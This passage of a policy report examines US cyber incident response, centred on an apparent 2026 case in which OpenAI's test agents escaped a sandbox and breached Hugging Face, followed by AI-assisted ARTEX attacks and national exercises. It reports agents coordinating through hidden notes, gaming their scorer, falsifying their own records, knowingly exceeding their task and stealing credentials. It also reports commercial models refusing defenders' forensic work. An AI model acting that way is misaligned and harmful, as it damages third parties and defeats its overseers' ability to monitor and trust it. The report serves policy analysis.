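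Keeping several agencies also has advantages. Financial regulators know how banks work, and criminal investigators know how to preserve evidence. Separate agencies can check each other's power, which matters when one of them can read private communications or order a company to shut down a system. South Korea's experience suggests that the power to give orders may matter more than the number of agencies, and that a sector regulator can hold that power.

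The last argument for having several agencies is that they avoid a single point of failure. This is a practical concern, because attackers hit the FBI and the CIA in 2026. But one agency can back up another only if it can do the other's job, and in the United States it often cannot. If CISA could not operate, the FBI could still warn victims, but it could not issue an emergency directive to federal agencies.

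## The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, but nobody had told the agents to leave the test or attack another company. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* calls this the first publicly documented cyberattack that an autonomous AI ran from start to finish. In the 2025 attack that Anthropic reported, by contrast, people chose the targets.

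Hugging Face contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after the intrusion ended.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI ran the test, called ExploitGym, in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, describes several earlier signs of trouble:

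- In May, agents working on other tasks began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. An OpenAI team noticed some of this, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On July 5, after the server had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they knew about.

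OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet again early the next day. The company says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the importance of the agents' notes, which helps explain why they treated the problem as a server flaw. But restarting after two days gave them little time to learn more.

Outside researchers later found another warning. Agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts on May 13 and apparently used them to look for weaknesses in the site, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times from September. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May 13 event, but the researchers thought the activity went further than OpenAI's report described. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, who found the evidence, said that catching the activity in May could have prevented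 the July attack. That is plausible if OpenAI had also tightened its other tests, since the May activity came from a separate training run.

### What each company knew

The table follows OpenAI's report. Hugging Face's steps come from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Dubach's summary of its later timeline. Times are in UTC.

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 11 | Tests continue | Agents enter production systems |
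| July 13 | Tests continue | Staff cut off the agents' access |
| July 16 | – | The company discloses the attack and says it has told law enforcement |
| July 17 | Staff ask Hugging Face whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data | – |
| July 19 | A tool raises an alert at 12:03, and staff begin stopping ExploitGym at 17:37 | – |
| July 20 | Staff find stolen Hugging Face credentials and call the company | Staff say they have already replaced two of them |
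| July 21 | The company announces that its models were responsible | – |
| July 29 | Staff shut down a remaining version from the same model family | – |

Hugging Face took about two days to shut the agents out. The agents entered on a Saturday, and in under 13 hours they went from running code on one system to controlling several groups of servers. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring eventually flagged the intrusion. The company then changed its alerts so that a serious warning would reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

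Before Hugging Face cut them off, the agents ran code on 41 of its production systems and copied four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the test (Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI was slower to start but then moved fairly quickly. Even so, in the five and a half hours between the July 19 alert and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

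The two companies found the connection partly by luck. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17 only as a worried customer. On July 20 it called again to warn about the credentials, and learned that the name of one of its servers had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as when OpenAI realized that both companies were investigating the same incident. Public accounts do not explain when Hugging Face first found the server's name or whether its staff had recognized it.

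Stopping the test was also much easier than making sure nothing related to it was still running. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work using the model family most responsible for the attack. Six days later it shut down another version it had missed.

### How 700 agents joined in

OpenAI let three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate the agents' behavior. The researchers spent six days at the company and examined more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

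About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a shared message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for a way to fool the software that scored them. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined anyway.

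METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked. Help Net Security and others had earlier reported that the agents were looking for the test answers. METR's explanation is better supported because its researchers could read the agents' reasoning. Neither explanation suggests the agents intended to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

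The evidence has some limits. METR had so much to read that it relied heavily on AI tools, which it says are often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the report, although METR says that no unmarked redaction affected its conclusions. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records that METR evaluated. They did this to fool the scorer, but investigators of an autonomous AI incident still cannot simply trust an agent's record of its own actions.

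METR's findings also leave some doubt about what ended the attack. Activity on the message board fell on July 12 because many of the agents' test runs stopped, and METR could not find out why so many stopped at once. Hugging Face still had to remove the remaining agents, some of which were copying its code early on July 13, but this might have been harder if all 700 had kept going.

### Why commercial AI models refused to help

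Hugging Face needed AI to investigate the attack because the agents had taken too many actions for people to review quickly. The daily totals in the company's timeline add up to 17,613 actions, according to Dubach. Staff first tried leading commercial models, but these refused because the analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

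The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. The company estimated that the model helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. Running it on their own computers also meant they didn't have to send the stolen credentials outside the company.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one. This is sensible for a company with the computers to run one, but a hospital or a small water utility might not have them. AI developers could also approve certain defenders in advance. OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into its Trusted Access program for vetted users. Advance approval would help only organizations that had applied before an attack, unless developers could also approve a victim within an hour or so.

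The chip company Nvidia, which later bought Hugging Face, cited the case in arguing for freely available models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that such models could sometimes help attackers more than defenders, and that developers should test them before release. The case supports Nvidia's point about defense, but it does not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, because attackers can download the same models.

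### What the government knew and did

Hugging Face had told law enforcement by July 16. A Reuters report carried in Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* identifies the agency as the FBI and says it knew about the hack before OpenAI called Hugging Face. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. OpenAI said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint after OpenAI took responsibility.

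After OpenAI's public announcement, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, an official told Reuters, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*.

CISA's role is much less clear. Hugging Face's disclosure mentions only law enforcement and private forensic specialists, and there is no known public account of CISA helping either company. There is also no public sign of a Cyber UCG. The known damage was probably too small to make this a significant cyber incident under PPD-41. But between July 13 and July 19, officials had little basis for judging what further harm was likely, because nobody knew the agents were still running at OpenAI.

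The government could have helped most by passing on technical clues. Only a few companies were likely to be running agents this capable, and the FBI or CISA could have asked each of them to check its logs for the addresses and accounts Hugging Face had found. If Hugging Face had already found the name of OpenAI's server, one such request on July 16 might have solved the case three or four days sooner. Hugging Face was safe by then, but OpenAI might have stopped its tests before the agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

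### Which PPD-41 role covers the developer?

PPD-41 gives roles to government agencies and to victims, but none to a company whose software carried out the attack. OpenAI was partly a victim, since the agents had broken into its servers too. It was also the main responder, held most of the evidence, and might have been legally at fault.

Only OpenAI could stop the agents. Hugging Face could shut them out of its network, and the owners of other services the agents used could close accounts, but the agents would have kept running. Finding the source was therefore part of containing the attack, unlike with NotPetya.

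No public plan gives any agency the job of contacting the developer. The FBI would probably be the right agency to do it, because it leads threat response. It would not need a warrant to ask a company to stop its AI agents, and most companies would have good reasons to agree.

### Medicare and the other escapes

OpenAI's agents used a customer's account at Modal, a cloud computing company, to help attack Hugging Face. Outside researchers have also linked the agents to activity on the RubyGems software repository and a disused German wiki. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders made them public.

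The most serious notification delay reportedly involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. According to reports, agents gained access on June 18, and OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on September 10. If those dates are right, the government learned of the access after 12 weeks, and at least ten days after OpenAI did. OpenAI could act quickly when it knew whom to call, since it called Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials.

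Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Those attacks came before the one on Hugging Face but became public later. Johnson links to Wall Street Journal and NPR reports that a Google model hacked three companies and a Meta model breached one. He writes that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Nobody has confirmed such a number, but undiscovered cases are likely, given OpenAI's record of missing its own agents' activity.

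### Did OpenAI break the law?

Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compared the case with the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that escaped. The main difference is that Morris meant to access other people's computers, while there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. Prosecutors could point out that the company restarted its tests after clear warnings, but that looks like carelessness rather than intent to break in.

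Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that lawmakers and lawyers are debating whether to use the anti-hacking law, Federal Trade Commission rules or new legislation, and that existing law may offer no clear answer. A victim could also sue for negligence. Hugging Face has not done so, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. A victim with heavier losses and no business relationship with OpenAI might be more willing to sue.

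### The Kill Switch bill and the inquiries

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, MeriTalk reported. The bill would also let federal authorities order a halt, according to a Reuters story posted by Lieu's office. There is no sign that the bill has become law. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

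The bill would have done little to stop the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could already turn off its test but did not know it needed to. Officials could not have ordered a shutdown before they knew whose agents were responsible. The requirement might have helped after July 19, when OpenAI spent ten days finding and stopping related models. A federal order could also matter if a developer refused to act.

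Six House members from both parties proposed a different bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. This bill comes closer to addressing what went wrong, because an outside auditor might have questioned the sandbox or the decision to resume testing on July 7. Writing in Tech Policy Press, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen also called for mandatory incident reporting. A reporting deadline that began when a developer discovered its agents' activity would have helped in the Medicare case, but not in the days before OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face.

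Several investigations followed:

- On July 31, Representatives Ogles and Ramirez asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), expressed concern that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack in real time.
- In August, 15 state attorneys general asked for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*.
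- In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry through his subcommittee on disaster management. He called OpenAI's failure to take stronger action "reckless", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and complained that the company had redacted important details from its report. He sent 16 questions and asked for answers by October 1, TechSpot reported. Senator Richard Blumenthal sent his own questions.
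- On September 30, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the disclosure did not prompt it.

Most of these investigations concern OpenAI's conduct. None is known to be examining why the FBI's early knowledge of the attack did not lead anyone to OpenAI. Answering that question would be more useful for planning the government's response to the next incident.

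### The October guidance on test environments

CISA and the NSA published their voluntary guidance on October 16, together with a Commerce Department center for AI standards. According to Johnson, it recommends that companies:

- write policies on when to shut down a model or a test
- search their test environments for hidden communication between agents
- let independent auditors check their controls
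- involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart a project, after briefing them on the risks.

The last recommendation might have changed two decisions at OpenAI. On-call staff let the test continue on June 27, and the company resumed testing on July 7 while its response leaders still did not understand the agents' message board. An executive who had heard about both problems might have kept the tests offline longer.

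The guidance also warns companies not to rely only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. That advice will be hard to follow. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers relied almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because their tests produce too much data for people to read. Some critics want companies to use established security firms as outside investigators instead of small nonprofits such as METR. OpenAI used both kinds of investigator after the attack, and CrowdStrike helped check its technical findings.

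OpenAI has announced that it will alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause the work if nobody resolves it, according to Otto. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim relies on hindsight, and an alert alone might not have been enough, because staff received one on June 27 and let the test continue. The automatic pause is therefore the more important change, provided staff cannot cancel it too easily.

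## The wave of AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

While Congress was still asking how OpenAI's agents had escaped, hackers were using AI attack tools such as ARTEX against banks, companies and governments. People decided whom to attack and why, so these were not autonomous AI incidents, but they showed how well American agencies could respond to attacks that moved much faster than usual.

### What ARTEX changed

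Companies have long hired penetration testers to break into their networks and find weaknesses. A tester normally runs a program, reads the results and decides what to try next. With ARTEX, the best known of the new tools, the user describes a goal. Several AI agents then split it into tasks, carry them out and choose the next steps, so one person can attack many organizations at once.

According to *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026), a developer using the name Autumn-27 posted ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 and said it was for authorized testing. ARTEX has no AI model of its own and connects to outside ones, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or China's DeepSeek. The FBI found that DeepSeek models were the most common on copies that attackers controlled. These models were capable and fairly cheap, and did not seem to refuse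 work described as penetration testing, according to *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

Amazon's decoy systems recorded AI agents, probably from ARTEX, searching for logins to commercial AI services. Attackers used the stolen accounts to pay for more searches, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026).

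In the fastest intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026).

CISA says the tools increase attackers' speed and scale but do not change their tactics or the flaws they exploit, MeriTalk reported. Ordinary precautions therefore still help. The South Korean financial institutions that lost data to ARTEX users lacked basic protections such as a second identity check at login, according to IBTimes Australia.

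### How long the official warnings took

Attackers were using ARTEX by August at the latest, according to the FBI. Autumn-27 removed the tool from GitHub on October 8 because of the abuse, but other people kept sharing and updating copies. The FBI published its warning on November 13, at least ten weeks after the first known attacks and six weeks after the first South Korean bank announced a breach. CISA published an alert on this type of tool on November 30.

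The FBI may have warned some organizations privately before then, or may have learned about the August attacks only later. Even so, the public warning was slow, given that the tool could get into a network in an afternoon. The EU's response team had issued a warning on November 5.

### Which attacks used AI tools

By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the public internet. This count is a poor measure of crime because some of the panels may have belonged to legitimate testers, and it excludes any behind a firewall.

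Specific campaigns are better evidence. The table draws on iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) and, for the last two rows, on Greig. Cairn is a tool similar to ARTEX.

| Target or attacker | Tool | Who made the link | Known scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup | ARTEX | FBI and Microsoft | Sign-in attempts at over 2,250 customers, with at least 162 compromised |
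| South Korean banks | ARTEX and Claude Code | FBI and CrowdStrike | Data on about 67,000 people |
| A South Korean gang | Mostly ARTEX | FBI | Over 90 organizations and about 8.2 million records |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | ARTEX | CrowdStrike | Over 200 organizations in 14 countries, with at least nine compromised |
| US aerospace companies | Cairn | Google | Not public |
| Universities in Asia | Cairn | Amazon | Several universities |

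IBTimes UK notes that the attackers tried to breach 2,250 ConnectWise customers, though some coverage treated all of them as breached. The 162 known victims would be about 7% of those customers, and Vapor Panda's nine about 4.5% of its targets. The true rates could be higher, since both victim counts are minimums. Success rates this low would frustrate a hacker working by hand, but they matter less when AI agents make the attempts.

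### The breaches at federal agencies

Greig lists nine federal bodies that disclosed breaches in the weeks before December 1:

- the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture
- the CIA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the federal courts.

Sky News Arabia, citing Axios, reports that hackers also targeted NASA and the Federal Reserve. UA.News' *FBI launches Countershift campaign against cyberattacks* cites a Reuters report of a breach of Cloud One, which holds sensitive Air Force data.

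Neither the FBI nor CISA has publicly linked any of these breaches to an AI tool. CISA says it responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure companies. It gave a single description for all three groups, and would not say how many federal agencies were affected or name any of them. Its statement does not cover the Pentagon or the courts, which are not civilian agencies of the executive branch. The FBI named no government department breached with ARTEX in its warning.

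Some of the breaches may therefore have involved no AI. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently': hackers are launching so many AI-based attacks* calls the CIA breach "AI-powered" but gives no source. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that an unnamed person told the Associated Press about that breach and said it affected an unclassified system and exposed nothing classified. Greig connects the Justice Department's breach with Qilin, a ransomware gang that was active years before ARTEX existed, though the gang could have adopted new tools since.

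The same caution applies to other big thefts that autumn. Hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29. Reuters mentioned the theft in an article about AI-powered attacks but did not say the thieves had used AI.

### The November outages

A series of technology failures in mid-November added to the confusion. The companies and the government said they had no evidence that any of the failures was an attack.

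| Date | Organization | What failed | Stated cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 11 or 12 (accounts differ) | Microsoft | Email and other workplace services worldwide | A defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Its network, which grounded flights nationwide for over four hours | A router replacement |
| November 16 | United Airlines | Systems needed for departures | A system outage, with no further detail |
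| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Customers' transactions | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple | Its app store and music service | An internal update |
| November 17 | NSA | An internal classified network | Scheduled maintenance |

Many officials and experts blamed a rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The most urgent became public on October 21, when researchers using AI revealed serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. CISA urged organizations to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline, according to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

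The evidence for this explanation is strongest in the NSA's case. Head Topics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Fox News that the PHP patches had kept some systems from restarting properly, including at the NSA.

The link to hurried patching is weaker for the other outages. Microsoft had started installing its faulty fix months before the PHP flaws became public. The company said AI had not caused the outage, but did not immediately say what the fix was for. The aviation agency was replacing hardware. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, blamed hurried patching for the outages in general, but only as what "appears to be happening", according to Singh in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*. The Wall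 Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times stated the link as fact, which goes further than the companies' explanations support.

### The three-day patching rule

The White House lists among its defenses a rule requiring federal agencies to fix certain especially dangerous flaws within three days. The deadline is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers find them, so it doesn't help once someone has broken in. It also leaves less time to test patches, and the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 showed how much damage one poorly tested update can do.

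Limiting the rule to the most dangerous flaws is therefore sensible. Of about 100,000 software flaws disclosed in 2026, 1,363 (about 1.4%) were known to have been exploited, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in The Business Times. If agencies can quickly identify the dangerous flaws, they can take longer to test patches for the rest.

### CISA's missing staff

Roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of CISA's workforce, left in the first months of Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026). About 600 of them took a buyout. Staff kept leaving through 2025, and the agency reportedly moved some remaining employees to immigration enforcement. The administration said it was refocusing CISA on its main duties, such as defending federal networks.

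CISA was hiring again by November 2026. The White House said on November 25 that the agency had waived its usual hiring limits, added more than 200 people and expected to add over 400 more in the coming months. At a hearing on November 19, lawmakers were told that CISA still had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, MeriTalk (2026) reported.

It is unclear whether that figure already allowed for the 200 recruits. If it did, CISA would still be about 600 people short after the promised hiring; if it didn't, CISA would be about 400 short, assuming nobody else left. According to Sabin, acting director Nick Andersen has also described plans for at least 600 further hires, which could eventually close the gap. But recruits need security clearances, and in June the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said hiring 600 people could take a year.

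### Private response firms turn victims away

Private firms do much of the emergency work for hacked companies, and in October many of them ran out of staff. The Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims on October 29 as it had from January to June, according to its chief executive, Guy Segal. Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms for *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (The Business Times, 2026). Many reported 30% to 100% more breaches in October, compared with either a year earlier or the rest of 2026.

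Some firms saw less of a crisis. Rapid7's cases rose 41%, but the number of severe cases stayed level. Sophos and Huntress had no more cases than a year earlier, although Sophos billed 23% more hours, so each case seems to have taken more work. These companies also sell security services, so they had little commercial reason to play down the danger. Their figures suggest the surge was real but uneven, and many of the extra attacks were minor. None of the totals show how many intrusions involved AI.

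Large companies often pay a response firm in advance to be available, an arrangement called a retainer. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, Google's response firm, said that during the shortage such firms were putting retainer customers first and turning down most other organizations that asked for help, according to Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*.

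Colonial Pipeline had help from the security firm Mandiant in 2021, but a small hospital with no such firm on retainer might have had trouble hiring one in October 2026. CISA has not said how many victims asked for its help that autumn or how many it could help.

### Countershift

On the day CISA published its alert, the FBI launched Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help organizations prepare for automated attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026), all 55 FBI field offices are taking part, and the campaign is open to everyone from the largest companies to local police departments. CISA and NSA experts are also involved. MeriTalk reported that the guidance covers six subjects, including stolen passwords used by software, harmful updates, and keeping essential services going during an attack.

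The most useful advice may be to decide in advance who can act in an emergency. CISA similarly told organizations in its alert to name the people authorized to contain an attack. If an intruder can gain administrator privileges in three hours, a night technician who has to wake an executive before disconnecting a server may lose much of that time.

But Countershift mainly offers advice and contacts. It does not give the FBI new powers or supply the emergency responders that victims could not find in October. It will also end around the beginning of March 2027, when many of CISA's recruits may not yet have started work.

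### Was there a Cyber UCG?

There is no public sign that the government convened a Cyber UCG. EdexLive's account of the measures the White House announced on November 25 does not include one. Some headlines called one of those measures, Gold Eagle, a coordination group, but it handles software flaws rather than intrusions. As with WannaCry, officials may have formed a group without announcing it.

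PPD-41 was apparently still in use, since a September 2026 FBI document cites it as the basis for the bureau's lead role in threat response. Under the directive, two of the affected agencies, such as the CIA and the FBI, could have asked for a Cyber UCG.

At least one breach probably counted as significant on its own. Greig links to an ABC News report that a Pentagon breach had exposed sensitive data on 3 million people. The White House budget office has generally treated a breach of 100,000 people's personal data as a major incident, and any major incident is automatically significant under PPD-41. That alone would not have required a Cyber UCG, but there was a good case for forming one, because several agencies were victims at once and the FBI, CISA and private firms each held part of the evidence about the same tools.

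### Who spoke for the government

No single official spoke for the government about the disruptions. Clayton, who became acting National Cyber Director after Sean Cairncross's removal, told a House committee there was no indication that the outages were related. Secretary of State Marco Rubio discussed hurried patching with reporters in Manila. The FBI's Brett Leatherman presented Countershift. When a reporter asked President Trump about the disruptions, he answered, "It's life", according to Alaska Native News' *‘We Demand Transparency and Investigations,’ Says Ramirez as Digital Breakdowns, Cyberattacks Proliferate*.

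Their statements were broadly consistent about the outages, but the government was less clear about how serious the attacks were. On December 2, two days after CISA's alert about numerous incidents, the government said that advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to Blaze Media's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026). The statement was largely about moving to stronger encryption, so the reassurance may have applied only to that.

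### A whole-of-government effort, or a leadership gap?

White House spokesperson Liz Huston told Sabin that the administration was taking a "whole-of-government approach" to cybersecurity. She pointed to Clayton's AI task force and the nomination of Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director. The administration can also cite the patching rule, Countershift and the new hiring.

Critics answer that constant turnover has left nobody clearly in charge and that CISA has too few staff to do its work. In late November, acting officials were running both CISA and the National Cyber Director's office. Trump's nominee to lead CISA, Michael LoSapio, faced opposition from both parties. Democrats also complained that the administration had been slow to explain the outages.

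Some of the criticism came from Trump's own party months before the attacks. In May, Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, said that the administration had "weakened CISA" and that Congress should expand the agency, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*.

The record supports the critics on staffing and leadership. The administration is trying to replace people its own policies drove out, and most of the new hires will arrive after the autumn attacks. Its agencies did work together on Countershift, but they started more than three months after attackers began using ARTEX.

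It is much harder to show that the gap caused any particular breach. Canada, South Korea and the European Commission had not made the same cuts, and attackers using AI got into important networks there too. A fully staffed CISA could probably have helped more of the victims that private firms turned away, and perhaps warned others sooner.

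## What exercises have found, and a test against an autonomous AI incident

No AI system acting on its own is known to have seriously harmed American infrastructure, so nobody has seen the government respond to such an incident. The nearest substitutes are exercises, in which officials and companies respond to a simulated attack. The government has run national cyber exercises since 2006, and in the last few years researchers have run some with an AI system as the attacker.

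### How Cyber Storm and GridEx work

Cyber Storm, CISA's national exercise, takes place about every two years. Players work from their usual desks, and nobody attacks a real network. Instead, a control team near Washington sends the players messages, called injects, describing what the simulated attack has done to their organizations, and they respond as their own policies require, according to CISA (2022).

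The first Cyber Storm exercise had 500 participants, according to HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*. The ninth, in April 2024, lasted three days and had more than 2,200 participants. They came from 35 federal departments and agencies, 13 states, 11 other countries and over 100 companies, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024). In the scenario, a fictional group called the NS9 Snakes exploited badly configured cloud services, mainly at food and farming organizations. CISA planned a tenth exercise for the fall of 2026, but the 2024 report appears to contain the latest published findings.

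GridEx is the electricity industry's equivalent. It has taken place every two years since November 2011, according to SANS's *Welcome to GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page*. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces the grid's reliability standards, organizes it. Utilities rehearse at their own sites, while senior people from industry and government discuss the same kind of crisis in a tabletop exercise.

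In 2023, more than 15,000 people practiced restoring the grid after a severe cyber and physical attack, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. SecurityWeek reported that over 370 organizations took part in GridEx in 2025, up from about 250, partly because NERC had made it easier to join. The 2025 scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026).

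CISA draws its findings from observers' notes, questionnaires, debriefings and two rounds of review meetings with the players. In March 2026, NERC published its lessons from the November 2025 exercise, with recommendations from the utilities' rehearsals and the executives' discussion, according to the American Public Power Association.

### The gaps that recur

After the first Cyber Storm, Homeland Security reported that responders had dealt fairly well with single attacks but had treated most of them as separate incidents, struggling to see that they belonged to one campaign. Responders also needed clearer roles and better ways to share information. NERC also recommended better information sharing after the first GridEx.

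Cyber Storm players had many of the same problems 18 years later. Several have also appeared in real incidents.

| Gap | Cyber Storm IX, 2024 | A real example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear contacts | Some players did not know whom to call inside or outside their organization | British health officials were at first unsure who should lead during WannaCry |
| Slow sharing | Officials debated how sensitive information was, though much of it was already public | Agencies passed material around by hand after SolarWinds |
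| Communications that fail | Some organizations lost their main channel and had no backup | Some British health staff used personal phones during WannaCry |
| Reports that get no answer | Players reported incidents and received no follow-up | Colonial's evidence took days to reach CISA, though here the delay was in the other direction |

The executives in the 2023 GridEx also recommended better coordination between industry and the federal government, along with ways to keep voice and data links working, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*. Communications are a particular concern because grid operators need phones to restart power plants, and phone networks need electricity.

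Cyber Storm IX came close to testing a Cyber UCG. Agencies rated the simulated attack High, the level at which an incident becomes significant under PPD-41. The Cyber Response Group, the White House committee that coordinates policy, thought the attack was large enough to be rated Severe and recommended forming a UCG, but the exercise ran out of time. Companies and agencies said they still did not know what the government would do once a UCG was formed.

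The organizers had a fixed schedule, so this does not show that a real group would take more than three days to form. But the largest national exercise ended without a full rehearsal of the main body for coordinating the response to a large attack. Staff shortages also kept some agencies from helping to rate the incident and made the FBI's part smaller than planned. CISA warned that a real conflict could leave agencies just as short of staff.

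The report also found that many cloud customers were surprised to learn that their provider could not see what was running on the machines they rented. Providers limit their own access for privacy and security. This matters for AI because a company that rents computers to an attacker may know who is paying and how much data the machines send without knowing what the software is doing.

### How much the exercises can prove

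CISA designs and runs Cyber Storm and writes the report on it, and NERC does the same for GridEx, so both grade exercises in which they have a stake. NERC can also penalize utilities that break its standards, which may make some reluctant to describe their mistakes. CISA's report is still fairly critical of the federal government, and an outside group reached similar conclusions. *Examining Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity and Resilience*, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law published after its own exercise, recommended revising how organizations share information and building more national capacity to respond.

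A bigger weakness is that players know the dates of the exercise in advance and often its general subject. CISA also held six events to prepare players for Cyber Storm IX. An exercise like this cannot show whether anyone would notice an unexpected intrusion on a Saturday, which is when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. Even with this preparation, some organizations in Cyber Storm IX had not discovered their cloud intrusion by the end of the third day.

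Organizations that skip exercises can do worse. After hackers broke into a federal agency through an unpatched flaw, CISA found that the agency's response plan was outdated and untested. This delayed help from outside specialists, according to Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach*.

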